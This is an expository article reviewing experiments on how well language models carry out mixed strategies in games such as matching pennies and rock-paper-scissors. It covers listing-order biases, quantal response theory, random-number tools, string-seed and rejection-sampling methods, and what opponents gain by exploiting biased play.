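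Most of the models favoured rock. Word frequency cannot be the whole cause, because "paper" is far more common than "rock" in the large text collections that Guo and colleagues checked. The models' choices also remained far from even when the researchers replaced the three names with random strings of ten letters. Listing order was part of the cause. When the researchers rearranged the names in the prompt, 11 of the 20 models favoured rock in all six orders, but others changed. GPT-4.5 usually chose the action that beats the one listed first. It played paper about 70 percent of the time when rock came first and rock about 75 percent of the time when scissors did. An opponent who knew the prompt could have beaten it far more often than one who knew only how often it played each action overall.

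Foster found similar habits when he switched reasoning off. Gemma chose the first-listed action in 78 percent of its replies in the game. Nemotron picked an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. Across all labels, Nemotron chose Top 55 percent of the time at k = 8, closer to equilibrium than any reasoning model. But this average again hid how much its choices depended on the letters.

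With reasoning off, Foster could also vary the temperature of the open-weight models. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 reduced the number of prompts on which it gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time from 122 to 2 out of 216. But a higher temperature also shifts play toward one half, which is right only for Row when k exceeds 2. At k = 8, where Column should play Left 12.5 percent of the time, Gemma played it 28.1 percent of the time at temperature 0.25 and 31.7 percent at 1.5.

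### Errors that depend on payoffs

Economists have a different account of noisy play, in which players make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium concept on this idea. In its logit version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff and the sum runs over all the player's actions b. The number λ, called precision, measures how strongly payoffs guide choices. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. Each player's expected payoffs take account of the other's noisy play, and a quantal response equilibrium is a pair of choice probabilities consistent with each other in this way. As the errors shrink to nothing, the logit version approaches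 a Nash equilibrium.

In asymmetric matching pennies with a base prize of 1, Top earns kq − 1 more than Bottom, and Left earns 1 − 2p more than Right. The two conditions are therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(kq − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

For k = 8 and λ = 1, if Column plays Left half the time, Top pays Row 3 more than Bottom on average, so Row plays Top with probability p = 0.953. Column then plays Left with probability q = 0.288, which lowers p to 0.787, which in turn raises q to 0.361. Repeating these steps converges to p = 0.843 and q = 0.335, whereas the Nash equilibrium is p = 0.5 and q = 0.125. With the same λ, the result would be p = 0.5 and q = 0.5 at k = 2, and p = 0.66 and q = 0.42 at k = 4.

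In these numbers, as in the behaviour of people and most of the models, Row plays Top more often and Column plays Left less often as k rises. Intuitively, a noisy Column player does not cut back on Left enough, so the big prize still makes Top worth playing. Column expects this and leans toward Right.

The size of the effect is harder to reproduce. If both players have the same precision, p at k = 8 never exceeds about 0.85, well short of the 95 percent or more that people and models reached. Giving the players separate precisions removes the ceiling. With the students' base prize counted as 1, precisions of about 11.4 for Row and 1.8 for Column reproduce the observed 96 and 16 percent. But two adjustable numbers can match two observed shares without explaining much. More generally, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that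 without extra restrictions on the errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. Even separate precisions cannot explain how Qwen and Gemini played against copies of themselves. At k = 8 they played Left less than one time in eight, which makes Bottom the better reply, yet they chose Top about 99 percent of the time.

A sharper test is to multiply every prize by the same factor. This leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged but raises the cost of mistakes, so the logit theory predicts that play will move toward Nash. With a precision of 0.1 per dollar, Row would choose Top 84 percent of the time at a $10 base prize, 60 percent at $100 and 51 percent at $1,000. In Foster's experiment, a tenfold increase in the base prize changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) also found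 little support for the predicted effect in human play, though a version of the theory in which players differ in precision fitted better. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, got a good fit to human data by adding risk aversion.

The logit formula has the same shape as the softmax formula for tokens, but precision would match the inverse of temperature only if the gap between the logits of "Top" and "Bottom" were always proportional to the gap between their expected payoffs. Precision has units, such as "per dollar", while temperature is a plain number that divides the whole logit, including the part that comes from an action's letter or place in a list. Foster's temperature tests show the difference. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 at k = 8 raised Qwen's share of Left from 52.4 to 57.2 percent and Nemotron's from 53.7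 to 59.2 percent. A player with higher precision, facing a Row player who favours Top, would have chosen Left less often. The reasoning models at k = 2 also preferred the first-listed action, which a player who responds only to payoffs would have no reason to do.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to estimate models' precision in a bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and decides which claims to challenge. In the equilibrium they calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always overstate and the rest tell the truth, so a player holding 3 or less bluffs two thirds of the time. They could estimate a precision for five models, between 0.53 and 1.11, but they caution that the estimate doesn't separate a model's preferences from its sampling temperature. Assuming that each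 model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as either type of equilibrium did.

The wording of the prompt changed how often one model bluffed by more than imprecision could explain. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time when it had the chance and the prompt told a story about claims and challenges. With two plainer descriptions of the same payoffs, it bluffed 65 and 67 percent of the time, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59 percent under all three prompts. There were only ten games per prompt, but GPT-4o-mini's jump is far too large to be chance. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to withdraw their earlier report that bluffing converged on an equilibrium rate. Some models had used up their token limit while reasoning and returned nothing, and the test program had filled in a non-bluffing move without flagging it. Including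 those moves pulled the average down to the expected figure.

### Following stated probabilities, with and without a record

To test whether the models could carry out a mixture they were given, Foster asked the same six to follow nine stated probabilities, from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. Reasoning made their answers less varied. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely action in all 3,840 of their reasoned replies. Qwen did vary its choices without reasoning, and its average error was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 18.4 when it reasoned. In its short answers, Nemotron favoured whichever action the prompt gave a probability for, choosing it 56 percent of the time when that probability was 1 in 100.

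The reasoning often included a made-up random draw. About 82 percent of Nemotron's replies and 65 percent of Gemma's contained phrases reporting the result of an imagined coin flip or random number. Most of Nemotron's and Qwen's replies also stated that the model could not produce real randomness. Jang and colleagues found that invented numbers cluster around a few values, which would explain why these imagined draws kept leading to the same action.

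In another condition, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier ones. Five of the six models improved their averages for the fair coin to between 49 and 55 percent, but they did so by switching actions from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. An opponent who always guessed a switch would be right at least 80 percent of the time against these models. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action, although independent coin flips would produce an even split in only about 12. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched less often and still chose the named action 65 percent of the time.

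When the target probability was one in three, Gemma and Qwen chose the rarer action a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and almost never chose it first. The other four models nearly always chose the likelier action whenever the probabilities were unequal. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely action 5 times in 960 decisions, compared with 166 expected. Seeing a record of past choices therefore let models correct their totals without making their next choice harder to guess.

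### Offering a random number

If models struggle to produce randomness, a developer can test whether they use it when it is supplied. Yang (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* with a game based on an old Chinese tale about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players choose an unused horse, and the faster horse wins a point, with ties split. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy because it makes every pairing of horses equally likely whatever the opponent does. Before each round, the program privately offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model was free to ignore.

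Yang paired five models in every combination, for ten races per pairing, under three prompts. The first included the story of the race, the second contained only the rules, and in the third the models were told that random choice was the equilibrium. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini, mostly followed their own plans under all three prompts, and Doubao kept sending out its fastest horse early. The three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used random choice more often when told that it was optimal, particularly against each other. Against the weaker models, they returned to choosing their own horses and won more races.

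That last result makes the scores harder to interpret, because Yang counted a choice as evidence of randomizing if it matched the offered horse. A model that spotted a pattern and exploited it would get a low score even though it played well. Ten races per pairing is also a small sample. Still, some models failed to play the equilibrium mixture even when they were told what it was and given a fair draw, so their trouble cannot have been only with generating random numbers.

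Foster made a similar offer in asymmetric matching pennies, giving models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt said they could use the tool if they found it useful, but didn't suggest any probabilities. On the stated-distribution task, all six models used the tool almost every time and nearly always converted the number into the right action. Their average errors fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0, roughly what perfect randomizing would produce with samples of that size.

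In the game, where no one told them the probabilities, they used the tool much less evenly. The table compares how often each model requested a number at k = 4 and k = 8 with its average distance from equilibrium over all six combinations of k and role:

| Model | Decisions with a draw (%) | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
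| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94 | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 7 | 18.5 | 19.1 |

Even perfect play would show an error of about 1.9 points for the commercial models and 1.0 for the open-weight ones, so Haiku was close to equilibrium. Haiku chose Top 55 percent of the time at k = 8, down from 95 percent. Gemma requested a number in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2, where the payoffs are symmetric, but it rarely did so when Row's prize was larger and kept choosing Top. Gemini also used the tool less as the prize grew, in every decision at k = 2 but in 38 percent at k = 8.

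Requesting a number did not guarantee the right probabilities. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron requested a number in 94 percent of its decisions but chose Left 30.6 percent of the time, above the required 12.5 percent. As Column at k = 4, Gemini requested a number in 80 percent of its decisions but chose Left in only 3.6 percent. Foster points out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number. The offer came with a paragraph about randomness, which may have prompted the models to consider mixing.

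### What an opponent could earn

To turn these departures into money, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into halves. He used one half to pick the opponent's best action and the other to measure how much that action earned. For the commercial models this meant learning from just five replies per prompt, and for the open-weight models from twenty. The gains below are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all the prizes and prompt versions:

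| Model | Opponent's gain without tool (%) | Opponent's gain with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Foster calculated that the data do not rule out gains of up to 14 percent against Haiku and 18.5 percent against Luna for an opponent who knew the model's exact choice probabilities for every prompt. Gemma became less exploitable even though its average error did not fall, probably because it started randomizing at k = 2, where its choices had previously followed the listing order.

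Nemotron's large figure comes mostly from the Column role. Without the tool it played Left 47 percent of the time at k = 8, and a Row player who always chose Top would earn 4.28, more than twice the equilibrium 1.875. The game is not zero-sum, so this would not have hurt Nemotron, which would have earned 1.53 a round against constant Top, slightly more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5. But Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its Column replies, so a Row player who could see the list could match its likely action and leave it with only about 1.05.

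## Can a model use its own sampling noise to carry out a mixture?

Most models in Foster's experiment came closer to equilibrium when they could request a random number from a tool. A model without such a tool still has a source of randomness, because the software makes a fresh draw for every token. A one-word answer depends on a single draw, usually with uneven probabilities. A reply of 30 or 40 tokens contains many draws, and simple arithmetic can combine them into a result with much more even probabilities.

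### Turning a string into an action

In October 2025, Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba of Sakana AI introduced *String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method based on this idea. The prompt instructs the model to write a complex random string, use the whole string to sample from the target distribution, and then answer. It does not specify the arithmetic, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mostly used two procedures.

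In one procedure, the model writes a string and adds up its character codes, the numbers by which computers store characters ("7" is 55 and "f" is 102). Asked for a fair coin flip, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a 32-character string beginning "7fG2#kL9" and decided that an even total would mean heads and an odd total tails. Thirteen of the characters had odd codes, so the total was odd and the answer was tails.

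For uneven targets the model more often used a rolling hash, which updates a running number with each character in order. To choose heads 30 percent of the time, it multiplied the running number by 256, added the next character's code and kept the last two digits. The first character, "8", gave 56. The second, "s", gave 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451, which it cut to 51. After the last character the running number was 29, which is below 30, so the model answered heads.

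An agent in the hiding game could add up the codes, divide the total by 8 and hide Left if the remainder is 0. If all eight remainders are equally likely, it hides Left one time in eight.

### Why the biases cancel

Suppose each character has an odd code with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Let the difference be the probability of an even total minus the probability of an odd one. Before the first character the total is 0, which is even, so the difference is 1. A new character leaves the total's parity alone with probability 0.4 and flips it with probability 0.6, so it multiplies the difference by 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. After n characters,

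P(even total) = (1 + (−0.2)ⁿ) / 2.

If each character independently has a 60 percent chance of an odd code, the total is even with probability 0.4 for one character, 0.52 for two and 0.5008 for four. With eight characters, the probability is within about one in a million of one half. An agent that hid Left only when three separate blocks of eight characters all had even totals would do so with probability 0.125001. Stronger biases also shrink, but more slowly. If 90 percent of characters had odd codes, the total of eight would be even 58 percent of the time, but the probability for 32 would be within 0.04 percentage points of one half.

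Biases did not cancel in this way in Jang and colleagues' failed prompt, where GPT-4o made up a number and compared it with a threshold. Only the first decimal digit matters in a comparison with 0.7, and GPT-4o's was always below 7, so one strongly biased token decided the answer. The string method spreads the decision over many weakly biased tokens, because every character counts equally in a parity sum. Even if 31 of 32 characters were the same every time, the sum would be odd half the time as long as the remaining character had an even chance of being odd.

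Arithmetic on a string cannot add randomness that the string lacks. If a model writes a particular string 30 percent of the time and always converts it to the same action, that action comes up at least 30 percent of the time. A model that chose between two memorized strings would make only one random choice, however long the strings were.

Misaki and Akiba prove two bounds on how far the resulting frequencies can be from an even split. The bound for sums of character codes assumes that the characters are independent and that their remainders, after division by the number of options, are not too unevenly distributed. Each added character then shrinks the worst possible bias, and with two options the bound matches the parity formula. The bound for hashing lets each character depend on the earlier ones, as a language model's characters do. It assumes that every character in the alphabet keeps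 some minimum probability at each step, and that the model converts the string with a formula drawn at random from a suitable family. The bias again shrinks exponentially with the string's length. Both bounds include a term for sampling error from a finite number of trials, which would affect even a perfect generator, and both assume that the model makes no arithmetic mistakes.

To check the assumptions, they analysed 5,000 of DeepSeek-R1's strings, which averaged 45 characters. Some characters were more common than others, but no small group dominated, and the parities of neighbouring characters were almost independent. The check compared characters at most three positions apart, so it would not have detected a model reusing whole stretches of text.

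### Results on stated distributions

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on five targets: a fair coin, a 30/70 coin, an even three-way choice, a 10/20/70 choice, and a choice among nine words, with eight at 8 percent each and one at 36 percent. They made 100 separate calls per target and repeated each experiment ten times. The comparison prompt also let the model reason before answering, so the main difference between the prompts was the string. The table gives the total variation distance from the target, in percentage points, for the two hardest kinds of coin and word choice.

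| Model | 30/70 coin, ordinary prompt | 30/70 coin, string | Nine words, ordinary prompt | Nine words, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Pseudo-random generator | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

With ordinary prompts, the models chose the likelier side of the 30/70 coin nearly every time. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came about as close to the targets as a pseudo-random generator, which misses them only because the samples are small. The other three improved but stayed clearly worse than the generator. If GPT-4o overshot the hiding game's 1/8 by 10.8 percentage points, it would lose 1.63 a round, more than if it always hid Right. The method also worked on o4-mini, whose temperature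 customers cannot change.

Misaki and Akiba then gave DeepSeek-R1 between 2 and 64 options, named with common English words. They compared the string method with higher temperatures, worked examples, lists of earlier choices, and 50 paraphrases of the prompt with the options shuffled. Shuffled paraphrases came closest to the string method when the target probabilities were equal but did worse when they were unequal, which suggests that removing a preference for certain positions is not enough.

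According to the bounds, longer strings should always be at least as good. In practice, DeepSeek-R1's error on the nine-word target fell from 45 points with 8-character strings to 14 points with 24 characters, then rose to 26 points with 128 characters. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes, which become more likely as the sums get longer.

### Rock-paper-scissors against ten bots

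Misaki and Akiba also tested the same method against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns, taken from a public collection. The model played 100 rounds against each, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The programs had access to both players' full history, while the model had none of it and made each choice in a separate call.

The model's average score was close to zero with the string method. It scored lower when the prompt asked for equilibrium play without mentioning a string, and it lost consistently when the prompt asked only for varied play.

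The equilibrium mixture earns zero on average against any opponent, so this is the right result, but the test could have missed a small edge for the programs. Luck alone would move the average of ten such matches by about 2.6 points, which could hide an edge of perhaps 3 points in 100 rounds. Hiding the history also helped the model. Foster's models switched actions too often when they could see their earlier choices, which this model could not. When each action comes from a separate call, a program that learns only from past rounds has nothing to exploit except uneven frequencies.

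### Longer reasoning and strings without sampling

Reasoning made the outputs of Foster's models less varied, but it helps when the model has a string from which to derive its choice. Misaki and Akiba had s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, write a string and derive a whole number from 0 to 127 from it, and they varied how long the model reasoned. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the numbers became markedly more evenly distributed as the reasoning grew from 512 to 30,000 tokens.

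They also had the model write 100 strings at temperature zero, including the earlier strings in each new prompt. The longer the model reasoned, the less a standard compression program could shrink the strings. They concluded that models can produce "high-entropy strings" by reasoning alone, without random draws by the software.

That conclusion needs care because a compression program measures repetition rather than unpredictability. The digits of pi hardly compress, for example, yet anyone can calculate them. At temperature zero, rounding effects aside, anyone who can run the same model on the same prompt can reproduce the string and the action that follows from it. The 100 strings differed because each prompt contained the previous ones. With an identical prompt every round, an agent would keep writing the same string. Longer reasoning may help a model spread out the randomness that sampling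 supplies, but at temperature zero sampling supplies essentially none.

### Small models and lazy procedures

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to invent or carry out a working procedure. On the fair coin, the string method increased the error of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B about fivefold on the paper's main measure, although it helped both on the 30/70 coin. Small models with extra training in reasoning did better, which suggests that arithmetic is the bottleneck.

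QwQ-32B failed for a different reason. It came close to the generator on every uneven target but did slightly worse with the string on the fair coin. Misaki and Akiba looked at 1,000 of its replies and found that 947 of the strings began with "7". That does no harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character's code. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with "7", and the model answered tails in 43 of those 45. Without these replies, the coin was nearly fair.

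A procedure that appears to use the whole string can have the same fault. DeepSeek-R1's rolling hash multiplied by 256 at each step. If an agent in the hiding game did that and kept the remainder after division by 8, only the last character would affect the result, because 256 is a multiple of 8. Any string ending in "8" would then send the item Left. Adding up the codes avoids this.

### Newer models and other remedies

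In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the randomness of strings generated by six more recent models. They collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each and compared the character frequencies with an even spread over the 95 printable characters. All six models heavily overused some characters, such as "#", "@" and the digits. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 different characters. Qwen3.5-27B often began its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". Counting single characters or neighbouring pairs cannot reveal this kind of repetition.

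They then asked five models for numbers from five continuous distributions, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They measured the largest gap between the share of a model's numbers below any given value and the correct share. A true random number generator would keep this gap under about 0.096 in 95 percent of samples of this size. The string method beat a direct request in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, but it met that standard in only one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was worse than a direct request on four of the five distributions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the gap on the uniform distribution from 0.717 to 0.241. With a gap of 0.241, an agent that hides Left whenever its number falls below 0.125 could still hide Left much more or less often than the intended 12.5 percent of the time.

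These results look much weaker than those of 2025, but the tasks differ. Producing exact numbers takes finer control than choosing between two actions, and DeepSeek-R1 had also improved only from 0.220 to 0.187 on the even spread. Guo and colleagues also fixed the strings at 16 characters, and DeepSeek-R1 had made more errors at that length than at 24. A simpler task in the same study is closer to choosing an action. Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions whose correct answers should have been spread evenly over A, B, C and D. With a direct request, 64 percent of the correct answers were C and 3 percent were A. The string method changed these shares to 38 and 15 percent, still far from even.

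Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also tested twelve open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They found that the string method can help when a model follows the instructions reliably, but called it "brittle" and dependent on the model.

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy that works even when the characters are unevenly distributed. The model writes two strings, shuffles each, and compares them position by position, writing 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, however uneven, each is equally likely to be the higher one. The only bias comes from ties, which count as 0. Sixteen comparisons give a binary number, which the model converts into a sample. This method had the smallest gap in 24 of the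 25 combinations.

However, the two strings come from one reply, so they are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the even spread, the gap was 0.342 before shuffling, 0.137 after it and 0.055 when ordinary code supplied the strings. Code-made strings gave the smallest gap for every model. Misaki and Akiba had found the reverse for DeepSeek-R1 on uneven targets, where the model's own strings beat fresh strings supplied in the prompt. The two findings are compatible, because Guo and colleagues had a program do the arithmetic in that comparison, while DeepSeek-R1 had to do its own and may have written strings that were easy for it to handle. A prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) gives the model a ready-made seed and tells it not to write one.

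Guo and colleagues warn that someone with enough access to the system or knowledge of the prompt could predict the strings, and they say nobody should use the method where money is directly at stake.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed action

A model's noise can also enter when it decides whether to accept an action that a program has proposed. *Flipping Against All Odds* introduced this approach, verbalized rejection sampling, in 2025. It adapts a standard statistical method for drawing from one distribution using samples from another. The program proposes an action by flipping a fair coin, the model accepts or rejects it in words, and the program flips again after a rejection.

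The correct chance of accepting action x is P(x) / (M × Q(x)), where P(x) is its target probability, Q(x) is the chance that the program proposes it, and M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x) over all actions. In the hiding game, the ratio is 0.25 for Left and 1.75 for Right, so M is 1.75. The model should accept Right every time and Left one time in seven. Of 14 proposals, on average seven are Left and seven are Right, and the model accepts one Left and all seven Rights, so Left makes up one in eight accepted actions.

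The experiment covered four models and 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted samples for each. Averaged over all the targets, the errors in percentage points were:

| Model | Direct request | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.1 | 5.4 |

Perfect sampling would show an error of about 3 points. Much of the gain comes from the outside coin, which leaves the model a difficult decision only when the program proposes the less likely action. For a 50/50 target, the model only has to accept every proposal. An error in the acceptance probability often produces a smaller error in the final mixture. With a target of 12.5 percent Left, accepting Left with probability 0.24 instead of 0.14 would raise the agent's share of Left to 19.5 percent, whereas the same ten-point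 error in a direct choice would raise it to 22.5 percent. At this target, the worst-case bound guarantees an improvement only if the model's acceptance error stays below about 14 points.

When the researchers removed the outside coin and always proposed the same action, Llama's error was 11.7 points, so the wording of the prompt accounted for part of the improvement. That part was fragile, since Llama often left M out of its calculation, and its error without the coin rose to 18.3 points when the prompt told it to include M. GPT-4.1-nano did worse without the coin than with a direct request.

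A model can also follow a fixed rule when deciding whether to accept a proposal. In one sample reply, Llama correctly worked out that it should accept a proposal one time in three. It then wrote that it could not generate a random number and rejected the proposal because one third is less than one half. An agent that always did this in the hiding game would never hide Left. A program that can flip a fair coin could also flip three and hide Left when all of them land heads, without using the model's noise. The method is therefore more useful for studying what models can do with a probability than for playing a game.

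### Does the result count as a deliberate mixture?

Of the four marks of a deliberate mixture, matching frequencies has the most support, at least for strong reasoning models choosing among a few actions. The evidence on labels is also encouraging, since DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to its target frequencies when the actions were randomly chosen words. But other models keep some of their habits, as the uneven answer positions in Qwen3.5-9B's questions show.

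Successive choices are independent if each comes from a separate call with the same prompt and fresh draws. In that case, strings that repeat the same opening characters distort the frequencies but don't make one round depend on another. In a single long conversation, the earlier strings stay in the context, and the model may copy or avoid them. The match against the ten bots does not test this because the model never saw its earlier moves.

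The string does not help a model respond to the opponent's payoffs, which is a separate skill. The prompt for the bot matches told the model to choose from "Nash equilibrium strategies", and in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is easy to find, with each move played one third of the time. In Foster's harder game, Nemotron usually requested a random number when playing as Column but still chose Left too often. A more accurate draw can even lower an agent's payoff. An agent that wrongly decides the hiding game calls for a fair coin loses more by flipping it accurately than by always answering Right.

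## What does an opponent gain by modelling the noise?

An opponent who knows how often an agent takes each action can gain the same average amount every round, however random the individual draws are. Noise helps the agent only if it brings those frequencies closer to the equilibrium mixture. How soon the opponent can do this depends on what it can observe and whether it can practise against a copy of the agent.

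### Why variance is no protection

Suppose the agent takes action a with probability P(a), and the opponent earns u(a, b) when it plays b. Its average earnings from b are

U(b) = Σₐ P(a) · u(a, b)

where the sum runs over the agent's actions. The formula contains the agent's probabilities and the payoffs, and nothing about how the agent makes its draws. The opponent works out U(b) for each of its own actions and plays the best one.

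In matching pennies, a model that always plays heads loses 1 a round to an opponent who can run it beforehand, while one that plays heads 60 percent of the time loses 0.2. Sampling noise cuts the loss by four fifths only because it lowers the chance of heads from 1 to 0.6. In the hiding game, noise that sent the item Left 40 percent of the time would raise the agent's loss to 2.8 a round, compared with 1 for always hiding Right.

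Variance makes the loss hard to notice at first. Over 25 rounds, the 60 percent agent loses 5 units on average but still finishes ahead in about 15 percent of matches. Over 100 rounds, it loses 20 units on average and finishes ahead in less than 2 percent of matches. The average loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number.

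### How many queries reveal the bias

An opponent only has to know which side the agent favours to profit in matching pennies. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) has models play a hider-seeker game with the same payoffs against an algorithm that forecasts their choices. The seeker's best response is to pick an action if its forecast probability is above one half, so forecasts of 51 and 99 percent lead to the same move.

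Suppose the opponent can send the agent's exact prompt to a copy of the model, and plans to bet on whichever answer comes up more often. In n replies from a 60/40 agent, the number of heads averages 0.6n with a standard deviation of √(0.24n). Heads is the majority 95 percent of the time when that average lies 1.645 standard deviations above n/2:

0.1n = 1.645 × √(0.24n)

This gives n ≈ 65. The same calculation for other agents, with exact counts for the small numbers, gives:

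| Agent's share of heads | Loss per round to an opponent who knows the bias | Queries needed to find the right side 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | about 6,800 |
| 55% | 0.1 | about 270 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 65 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Halving a small bias halves the agent's loss but quadruples the number of queries needed to detect it, so an opponent can find large biases with few queries but has little reason to look for small ones. After five replies, an opponent can identify the option the agent favours 68 percent of the time if the agent splits 60/40 and 99 percent of the time if it splits 90/10. This helps explain how an opponent that had seen only five replies per prompt could profit from the commercial models Foster tested.

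In the hiding game, the seeker needs to know whether the agent's probability of Left is above or below 1/8. If the agent hides Left 20 percent of the time, the seeker needs roughly 80 queries to determine this with the same confidence, and then earns 1.4 a round instead of 0.875. If the agent hides Left 15 percent of the time, the seeker needs about 550 queries and then earns 1.05.

### Past moves, a copy, or the weights

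An opponent who sees only past moves has to learn the agent's bias while playing, but it can bet from the start on whichever move the agent has made most often so far. Against a 60/40 agent whose choices are independent, it earns about 9 units on average in the first 65 rounds, compared with 13 for an opponent who knew the bias all along. If there is only one round, the opponent can rely only on how such models usually play.

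An opponent who can query the same model can learn how it plays before the first round, and can use a learning algorithm to search for its weaknesses. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximize its own reward against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a game called Trust-and-Split. During training, the small model's reward rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell, and a run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that a much smaller model can find a fixed opponent's weaknesses, but it does not show that those weaknesses lay in how the larger models randomized. A third opponent, trained to follow a policy resembling tit-for-tat, resisted exploitation, and the learner ended up cooperating with it.

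An opponent who has the weights can calculate the exact probability of a one-token answer. If the agent reasons first, the opponent has to estimate the probability by sampling replies, though it can generate as many as it likes. If the agent reads messages from its opponent, the opponent can also test messages in private and send the one that shifts the agent's choice most. But the weights give only the distribution, so an opponent who knows that the chance of heads is exactly one half still wins nothing on average unless it also has the seed. At temperature zero the output is almost deterministic, so the weights and the prompt are enough to predict it.

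The table shows what each opponent earns per round in matching pennies if it knows the agent's prompt and the agent's choices are independent:

| Opponent | Agent always plays heads | Agent plays heads 60% of the time | Agent plays heads 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only past moves | 1, once it has noticed | Approaches 0.2 over some tens of rounds | 0 |
| Can query the same model | 1 from the first round | About 0.18 from the first round after 65 queries | 0 |
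| Holds the weights | 1 from the first round | 0.2 from the first round | 0 |
| Holds the weights and the seed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Knowing an opponent's strategy helps only a player who can work out the best response to it. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested this with computer-generated card games in which models played against fixed programs. The rulebook sometimes described the program's strategy, which raised the models' average result by 0.72 chips a game. On five games that could be solved exactly, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 with the description, and 0.81 and 0.71 without it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way.

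### Prompts the opponent cannot see

An agent's prompt often contains things its opponent doesn't know, such as the developer's instructions or private notes. Suppose hidden instructions make an agent play heads 90 percent of the time in half of its games and 30 percent in the other half. The agent plays heads 60 percent of the time overall, so an opponent who can't tell the games apart earns 0.2 a round. An opponent who can tell them apart earns 0.8 in some games and 0.4 in the others, or 0.6 on average. Extra information never lowers the average an opponent can earn, because the opponent can ignore it.

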